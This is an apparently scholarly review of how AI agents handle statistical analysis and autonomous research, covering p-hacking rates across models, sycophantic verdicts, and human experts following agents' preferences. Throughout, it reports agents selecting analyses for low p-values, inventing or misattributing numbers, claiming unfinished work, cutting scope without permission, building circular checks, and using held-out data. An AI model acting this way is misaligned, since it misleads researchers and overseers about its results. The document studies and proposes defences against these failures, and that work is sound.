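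Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's most similar estimate was 2.30 (p = 0.055). Unlike them, Luna excluded managers, used a different kind of standard error and kept some restaurants they had dropped. All these choices are defensible, and together they moved the p-value below 0.05.

| Agent | Reported p-value | Same analysis chosen when favourable | When unfavourable | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
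|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

The corrections are much smaller than in the simulated trial, probably because the instructions fixed the question and the general design. The three OpenAI models still favoured significant results. In Luna's replays, each way of measuring employment was at least twice as likely to be chosen when it gave the lowest p-value, and one was 12.6 times as likely. The p-values from these replays also bunched just below 0.05.

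Claude Sonnet chose nearly the same analysis every time. In 97% of its replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result, and on the full data it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of replays, so its training may have included the expected answer, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. Yet the same model led with a false significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

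Luna's stated intentions were no more reliable. In another test, it analysed survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state for a client who favoured immigration. It ran the same regression for six outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate", which went against the client's views. The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to a corrected 0.030. The upper limit of the corrected value was still below 0.05, so the finding remained statistically significant.

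### Agents that correct their own p-values

The agents often noticed the problem themselves. In the simulated trials without effects, many reports counted the tests that the agent had run and corrected for their number. All but the first column of results below cover only the reports that led with a significant finding:

| Agent | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 | Median tests counted | Correction applied somewhere | Corrected p-value in the opening | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
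|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Opus counted about four times as many tests as Luna but led with a significant result much less often, so more searching was not associated with more false findings. With 378 tests of true null hypotheses, about 19 should be significant by chance, so Opus probably had a significant result available in nearly every trial and often did not lead with one.

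The headline rates also make the Claude models look a little worse than they should, because the openings of their reports often included a warning that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance. Multiplying the first and last columns gives the share of all reports whose opening presents a significant finding and no concrete reason to doubt it. This share is about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. All four are far above 5%, but the Claude models look much better by this measure. A program that collected only the reported p-values would miss the warnings, because no agent ever returned the corrected number as its main p-value.

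Gunsilius and colleagues argue that such corrections would be unreliable even if every report displayed them prominently. A Bonferroni correction requires a list of tests that is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the analyst might have reported. An agent counts only the tests it ran, and different data would have led it to run different ones. Gelman and Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths, and researchers can now observe the other paths by replaying the agent.

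Sol's analysis of the restaurant data shows how arbitrary the count of tests is. Sol's original run counted 26 specifications and used the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that here multiplies the p-value by 26, raising it from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests. At least a quarter of the replays chose an analysis outside the original 26, so the list was too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it had already made the finding non-significant. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

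Correcting for every test also discards real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and for none in the other nine, although the evidence was similar. Sol kept the finding in 30 of the 49 trials. A different correction compared each p-value with those from 51 trials without effects in which Sol had reported the same analysis, and it kept the finding in 39. This correction takes less computation than running separate replays for each data set, but it requires simulated null data that resemble the real study.

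### Refusals and pliable verdicts

Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on data from published studies that had found little or no effect. Under ordinary instructions the estimates were stable, and the agents refused direct requests for p-hacking. But when the request was framed differently, both agents searched through specifications. The estimates moved more in observational studies, which leave more choices open, than in randomised experiments.

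These results are compatible with the high rates in the simulated trials. A request for a compelling finding doesn't sound like misconduct, so an agent has little reason to refuse it. The agents in the simulated trials could also choose among 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up time, whereas Asher and colleagues gave their agents a specific question.

An agent can also change its conclusions while its estimates remain stable. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. According to Vaughan's summary of this research, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), wording that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis did not change, but the agents left out a rule for judging the results. A corrected p-value would not help, because the distortion comes after the calculation.

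Vaughan also describes a test in which Codex judged whether published findings could be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74%, but its detection of irreproducible findings fell from 90% to 60%. If the test had included only reproducible findings, the prompt would have looked like an improvement.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes failures of intelligence, such as using a poor method or missing a violated assumption, from failures of integrity, such as p-hacking and motivated reasoning. Reliable analysis needs both intelligence and integrity. Luna's restaurant analyses showed few failures of intelligence. A stronger model judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound, and 99.5% passed after a second model audited those judgements. A reviewer who checks each analysis by itself would therefore approve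 almost all of them, even though Luna's choices clearly depended on the p-values.

### Many AI analysts

Agents also make it easy to repeat the many-analyst projects that once needed dozens of research teams. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI analysts, one dataset*, gave the same data and hypothesis to many AI analysts. The analysts chose different control variables, regression methods and standard errors, and often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the underlying language model or the outlook assigned to the analyst shifted the results.

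In *Nonstandard errors in AI agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same hypotheses about stock-market data. The agents differed widely, particularly in how they measured the quantities, and different Claude models consistently made different choices. Written criticism from other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents highly rated papers reduced it a lot, but they were largely imitating the examples, so their agreement is weak evidence that the chosen measures were right.

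A researcher could use this variety much like a specification curve, by running many agents and publishing the full range of answers, but a less careful one could publish only the most convenient answer. Both analyses would be defensible, and a reader who sees only one result could not tell which researcher produced it.

The variety and the rates of 54% to 98% may also change quickly as models improve. *The agentic garden of forking paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that agents told to adopt views for or against immigration tended to produce estimates that matched those views. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported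 a significant result in line with its assigned view. GPT-6-Luna still led with significant findings in nearly every simulated trial, so resisting one kind of pressure did not protect it from another.

### Human reviewers and the agent's preferences

Researchers rarely publish an agent's first answer without reading it. People usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

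Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, worked with Claude Code to assess whether an advice service had made farms more productive. They then recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end the service. The task involved four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know its preference had been assigned.

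Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's preferences on the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Its preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller and uncertain effect (17 points, p = 0.069). By then, the earlier choices had probably pushed the estimate above or below what the cooperative needed to justify the service.

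Most participants did not seem to notice the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much participants followed the agent.

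The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That matters little for an effect as large as the 86%, but the 82% comes from an exploratory analysis and deserves more caution. Following the agent was not in itself a mistake, since both options were defensible. According to IT之家, using the agent also reduced the share of analyses with serious flaws from 55% to 6% and the median time from 90 minutes to 65.

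Human oversight may work better for outright errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, though they finished less of it. Such checking can catch a wrong formula, but it is less useful against selection, where the agent chooses a correct formula for its p-value.

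The agent in the farming trial had random preferences, which would push estimates up about as often as down. If an agent instead prefers whichever specification is significant, and experts follow it nearly as readily, their approval will add little protection against false positives. Their involvement would also make the replay correction harder to apply, because the final analysis would depend partly on human choices that can't be replayed. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest agents either present the best arguments for both options or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first would also guard against p-hacking if the user had to choose before the agent ran any regressions.

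## AI agents that run a whole research project and check their own work

Research agents do more than coding agents that hand an analysis to an expert. They choose a question, find data, fit models, judge the results and write the paper, sometimes without any human input. The same system therefore chooses the model, calculates its diagnostics, decides whether they are good enough and describes them to the reader.

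A well-known early example is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how the system's developers selected three of its manuscripts from a larger batch and submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

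A review score is also a diagnostic, and a paper can earn a good one without being right. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of the same system by Beel and colleagues, which found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of a later version and of a rival system, Agent Laboratory. The systems used test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which reported these tests, lists two more faults: misleading use of metrics and reporting only the positive results. Human researchers also make all four of these mistakes.

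An agent that picks its own research question can adjust the question too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that wrote five papers without research input from people. The kind of research it did depended on the one or two sentences that set its research area. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but low on novelty and generality.

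### 135 papers on open problems

A weak paper from such a system may reflect a bad question or bad execution. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates execution by having scientists set the questions. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also approved a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted each agent up to five times to let it review and improve its own work.

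Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. An AI judge checked whether each paper's claims matched its code and logs (integrity), whether it was complete, and whether it met the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers meeting every integrity criterion | Papers meeting at least 90% of them | Average share of integrity criteria met |
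|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90% |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 54–67% |

The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). In 23 papers, the agent used held-out data during development.

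A single unmet criterion fails a paper, so the result of zero valid papers sounds worse than it is. In 128 cases, required files or records, such as a time-stamped plan or the logs of individual training runs, were inadequate. A human author might easily fail that test too. The integrity result is harder to dismiss, because accepting papers that met 90% of the criteria raises the number of passes only from 21 to 31.

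The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote the highest-scoring papers. It agreed with human experts on about 80% of the major weaknesses that they had raised and that the criteria covered, but it could still have been lenient towards its own work. The newest agents seem to be improving quickly. False claims of completed work appeared in 11 of 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, 2 of 15 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 1 of 15 by GPT-6 Astra.

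### Lenient self-verification

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents had not caught these problems. They found lenient self-verification in 58 of the runs, where an agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

One example concerns the variance inflation factor (VIF), the measure of overlap among predictors. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was testing a theory of colour perception. Its checklist contained the correct formula, VIF = 1/(1 − R²), marked "[pass]", but its program calculated 1/R². The mistake reverses the diagnostic:

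| Share of a predictor's variation that the others explain | Correct VIF | Value from the agent's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 |

With a threshold of 10, the faulty program would approve a predictor that nearly duplicates the others and reject one that barely overlaps with them. The agent had checked that it had the right formula, but not that its program used it. Lee and colleagues do not infer intent to deceive. The agent did run its studies, and the task allowed the negative result it reported.

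Other checks failed because the agent derived them from the work they were supposed to test. Claude Fable 5 planned to evaluate four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the runs included only one setting for these families. The agent then built a completion checker from that program's list of runs, so the checker counted 41 of 41 runs as complete even though four planned runs had never started.

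In 34 of the 64 runs, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, they reduced the scope of the work without permission. A plasma-physics run by the model Kimi K3 did both. Its plan allowed a gap of up to 0.35 between its reduced simulation and a published result, and required one adjustment and a new test if the gap was larger. The gap was 0.85, but the agent skipped the adjustment, compared only the trend and order of the results, and described this fallback as preregistered.

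Lee and colleagues compared different papers by the same agent and found that longer runs did not meet more of the criteria.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Better detection alone would not solve the problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of models and software on 100 tasks based on published papers, for a total of 800 runs. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work, then reported the conclusion unrevised. The exact percentage deserves caution because an AI judge assigned the labels, and Fei and colleagues consider the group of labels that includes this one less reliable than the rest. Still, the pattern was among the ten most common in seven of the eight combinations.

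They also found overclaiming or hidden negative results in 78% of runs and circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69%. In one task, an agent had to search for a design that minimises errors in a quantum computer. Its program returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if someone changed a setting, which the grading program never did. The agent described this arrangement openly in the code, but a grader looking only at the answer would miss it.

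The newest agents in *Into the Unknown* made far fewer unsupported claims, which suggests that Fei and colleagues are too pessimistic about stronger models. Fei and colleagues, who tested older models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mini, think stronger models are unlikely to eliminate such claims because the agents can already compare a report with their own files but don't.

Agents can also make false claims about their own validation. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an agent that combined several image classifiers and tested the stability of its choice by repeating the selection on 40 resampled data sets. Three classifiers appeared in 38, 25 and 22 of the 40 selections. The agent later added a fourth classifier, which had not been part of the test, and did not repeat the test. It then reported that the core of its final model appeared in more than 90% of resamples and called the selection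 "bootstrap-validated", although only the first classifier had exceeded 90%.

All three counts were real, so a program that only checked whether each reported number appeared in the logs would accept them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates fabrication, where nobody produced the reported number, from misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Detecting misattribution requires a record of which run produced each number.

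Invalid calculations do not always reach the final report. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts examined reports from multi-stage analyses in which the evidence was sometimes too poor to justify continuing. The agents acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the decisions where they should have stopped (interval 31% to 61%). In 17 of 32 sampled failures, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 reports withheld the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute.

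*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is more encouraging. It reviewed two open-ended projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments or data, although seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agent also supplied code to reproduce its results. Some collaborators thought it had settled on a negative result too early, which they considered similar to gaming the task. Two projects can't establish how often agents misreport, but together with GPT-6 Astra's 11 clean papers, they show that a research agent can report its work accurately.

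### The inversion problem

Even an agent that calculates and reports everything correctly may pick the wrong model if it relies on one overall score. A candidate that damages an important part of the space can have a higher average score across many regions or groups than one that does not. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) calls this an inversion.

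In a hypothetical example, a model's overall score is the average of its scores in ten regions. One change raises the score in nine regions by 0.01 each and lowers it in the tenth by 0.08. The average rises by (9 × 0.01 − 0.08)/10 = 0.001, so an agent that maximises the average will accept the change.

Srinivasan and Paragiri's real case is a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires around the world. It predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, looked for a better global formula using inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. It could not write rules for particular places. A term that reduces predicted fire everywhere helps in the low-fire regions but does harm in the boreal forests of the far north, which really do burn. The agent produced two serious candidates of this type:

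| Candidate | Global score | Change in the boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reduction | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler reduction | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The stronger version scores 0.0007 higher overall but makes the boreal predictions much worse. Srinivasan and Paragiri say that the global score "points the wrong way", but also that a gap of 0.0007 is within its noise. Their example shows only that the global score could not be used to separate the two versions, not that it is systematically higher for the harmful one. An agent that picks the higher score would still have chosen badly here.

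Their remedy is a separate program that monitors the agent. When the agent makes a decision, the program sends each region's results to a second language model, which can reject the candidate or order more work. In this run, it rejected the stronger version and accepted the gentler one. The agent used the same language model, so the benefit must come from the second model's separate role and the evidence it received, not greater ability. In two other runs, the program stopped the agent from finishing too early, though one of them still ended with the original model. Adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions had not improved the final results.

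The only evidence for the remedy is one clean run. Regional checks also bring back the multiple-testing problem, because with enough regions, some will look worse by chance after any change. Someone has to decide in advance which regions matter and how much damage is acceptable.

Leaked variables can invert the ranking more clearly by giving an unusable model the top score. On Bao and colleagues' Chinese hospital records, excluding the leaked variables lowered one automated modeller's precision-recall score from 0.28 to 0.14.

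### Theories written after the results

A statistical result is more convincing if a theory predicted it. Language models make an accompanying theory less informative because they can write a plausible one for almost any result. In 2025 the finance researchers Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov demonstrated this. They searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, built from company accounts, and kept 96 that passed a demanding series of tests. They then had a language model write three complete papers about each predictor, with a different theoretical justification in each.

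The tests were strict, so some of the 96 predictors may be real. But the theories add no evidence, because the model wrote them to fit known results. A reader who saw only one of the three papers could easily believe the theory came before the results.

When analysis takes less work, the number of papers also grows. In a 2025 article in *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues counted 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition using NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health. About four such papers appeared per year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. The timing and the formulaic style suggest that AI tools contributed, but the counts do not show how the papers were written. If many teams each test one pair of variables and publish only significant results, the literature as a whole becomes a specification search with no record of how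 many tests were run.

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich automates economics research from start to finish. Its agents find a policy question, download public data, estimate the policy's effect and write the paper. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) counts 912 of these papers and compares them with 41 by human economists. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes a blog post that analysed 651 APE papers for the style of argument AI agents think human readers expect.

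APE ranks its papers against human research in a tournament refereed by language models (*HLER*, 2026). According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, rewording a paper without changing its content can alter the score an AI reviewer gives it. An agent that optimised its tournament rank could therefore improve its wording instead of its evidence.

### Experiments designed to refute the claim

An agent writing software can run the program to see whether it works. Running a new regression on old data is not a comparable test, because it may only add another plausible interpretation. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, therefore want agents to focus on trying to refute claims. Under their proposal, every result would come with the best available attempt to refute it, and reviewers could use their own agents to challenge the analysis.

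They illustrate the need with NHANES data from 2017–2018. One agent had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no association. Both had to make defensible choices. Here are their estimates on the same scale, as the change in a depression score that runs from 0 to 27:

| Agent's goal | Change per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
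|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe the conclusions as conflicting. The second interval includes the first estimate, so the second agent avoided significance mostly by producing a less precise analysis. Even the significant effect is tiny. The example shows how easily an agent can obtain or avoid significance on request, but not that the data support opposite effects.

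The proposal takes advantage of agents' ability to check claims as easily as they make them. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an agent that designs a sequence of tests that could refute a hypothesis and controls the overall error rate. Its judgements were comparable to those of experts with doctorates and took a fraction of the time. However, it works only with existing databases. If both vitamin D levels and depression depend on how much time people spend outdoors, and nobody measured that time, an agent cannot find the problem by reanalysing the survey. A trial that assigns vitamin D at random would address it, which is why Fa and Culjak ultimately want agents to design new experiments.

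An agent can also choose a refutation test that its claim is sure to pass. In 45% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent set an unreachable condition for disproof. The test is more useful if someone else chooses it, or if the agent must commit to it before seeing the data.

### Error control that an agent cannot skip

An agent that tests 2,000 hypotheses with no real effect behind them at the 5% level will find about 100 significant results by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) presents software that makes every test count against a shared error budget. The software limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those it reports.

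The software uses a method called LORD, which handles hypotheses one at a time as they arrive. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery earns some back. The threshold for test t is

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋ₛ,

where α is the target rate, W₀ the starting budget, and the γs a fixed series of shrinking weights. The sum runs over the times s of all earlier discoveries. With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, the first weight is 0.0535, so the first hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. If it succeeds, the threshold for the second rises to 0.0025. If it fails, the threshold drops to 0.00006. In Sargsyan's example the first hypothesis succeeds, and the second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold but fails this one.

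Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true effects:

| | Every test at 0.05 | Shared error budget |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects found | 128 | 58 |
| False findings | 90 | Fewer than 1 |
| False discovery rate | 41% | 1.1% |
| Power | 64% | 29% |

The software removes nearly all the false findings but also loses more than half of the real ones. The actual rate of false findings, 1.1%, is far below the 5% target, so a less cautious version could probably recover some of the real findings.

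The guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid, which the simulation assumed. In a case study on a wine data set, Sargsyan's original test treated overlapping rounds of cross-validation as independent. On null data, such a test rejected 37% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%. On the wine data, three of five supposed improvements came out significant under the original test, with p-values low enough to pass even the strict thresholds. With a valid test on separate held-out data, none was significant.

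The agent must also not see the held-out data. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the held-out data file was, rewarded it only for accuracy and instructed it to use any data it could find. All 99 working programs it wrote read the file. When they ran in a restricted environment without the file, none could read it. With ordinary instructions, none of the programs it wrote tried to read the file. The main software does not yet use this restricted environment, so Sargsyan has tested the two protections separately.

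Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this approach doesn't require knowing how many analyses the agent might have run. The agent can try anything on the exploration data, since only tests on the held-out data count. But each hypothesis needs its own portion of held-out data, because the agent learns from earlier results. With 100,000 held-out observations, 2,000 hypotheses would get 50 each. The software also can't detect a deliberately weak baseline that makes any new model look like an improvement.

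### Reviewers that rerun the code

Journals could ask agents to check papers, but it matters what the agents check. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that AI reviewers should examine evidence instead of predicting the scores that human reviewers would give. In their model, reviewers can verify a share q of papers and must judge the rest by appearance. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is

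ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the errors in judging by appearance, divided by the variance of true quality. These are some values:

| Papers submitted, relative to capacity for verification | Share verified | ρ if r = 1 | ρ if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice | 50% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Ten times | 10% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

As verification becomes rarer, authors gain more from improving a paper's appearance. Beyond a certain point in the model, they gain nothing from trying to be right. You and colleagues call this collapse a "mathematical inevitability", but only on the assumption that submissions keep growing while the capacity to verify them does not. If agents reduced the effort of checking papers as fast as the effort of writing them, the share of verified papers would stay the same. The model also assumes that verification is error-free.

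Access to the underlying files seems to help AI judges. Fei and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 50 runs. One read only the transcript, while the other could also inspect the code, data and logs and execute programs. Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The first found 64% of the failures the experts had identified, and the second found 81%. The second judge also had detailed instructions, so file access may not account for the whole difference.

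Reviewing agents still miss errors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), agents audited 50 research claims from each of three systems. They were less accurate on the two systems without DiscoveryAgent's structured record of its work, particularly when the auditor was a weaker model, so good records matter as well as good reviewers. In another case, agents caught inflated scores only seven times out of nine. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) separates the roles further. The research agent never has access to the test set, a second agent calculates the score with a standard program, and a third looks for signs that the first has gamed the evaluation.

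Reviewers can also raise false alarms. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. For the three best agents, the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. A journal that treated every mismatch as an error would wrongly accuse many authors. An agent that reruns the original code avoids this problem but may repeat any mistakes in it.

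Rerunning the code would have exposed many of the false claims in *Into the Unknown*, but it does not show whether an agent selected an analysis for its result. The programs that Gunsilius and colleagues collected from agents in their simulated trials ran correctly, even though the agents had chosen many of the analyses for their low p-values. Replaying the agent can detect this selection if the agent repeats the same analysis often enough, which is less likely when it also chooses the research question.
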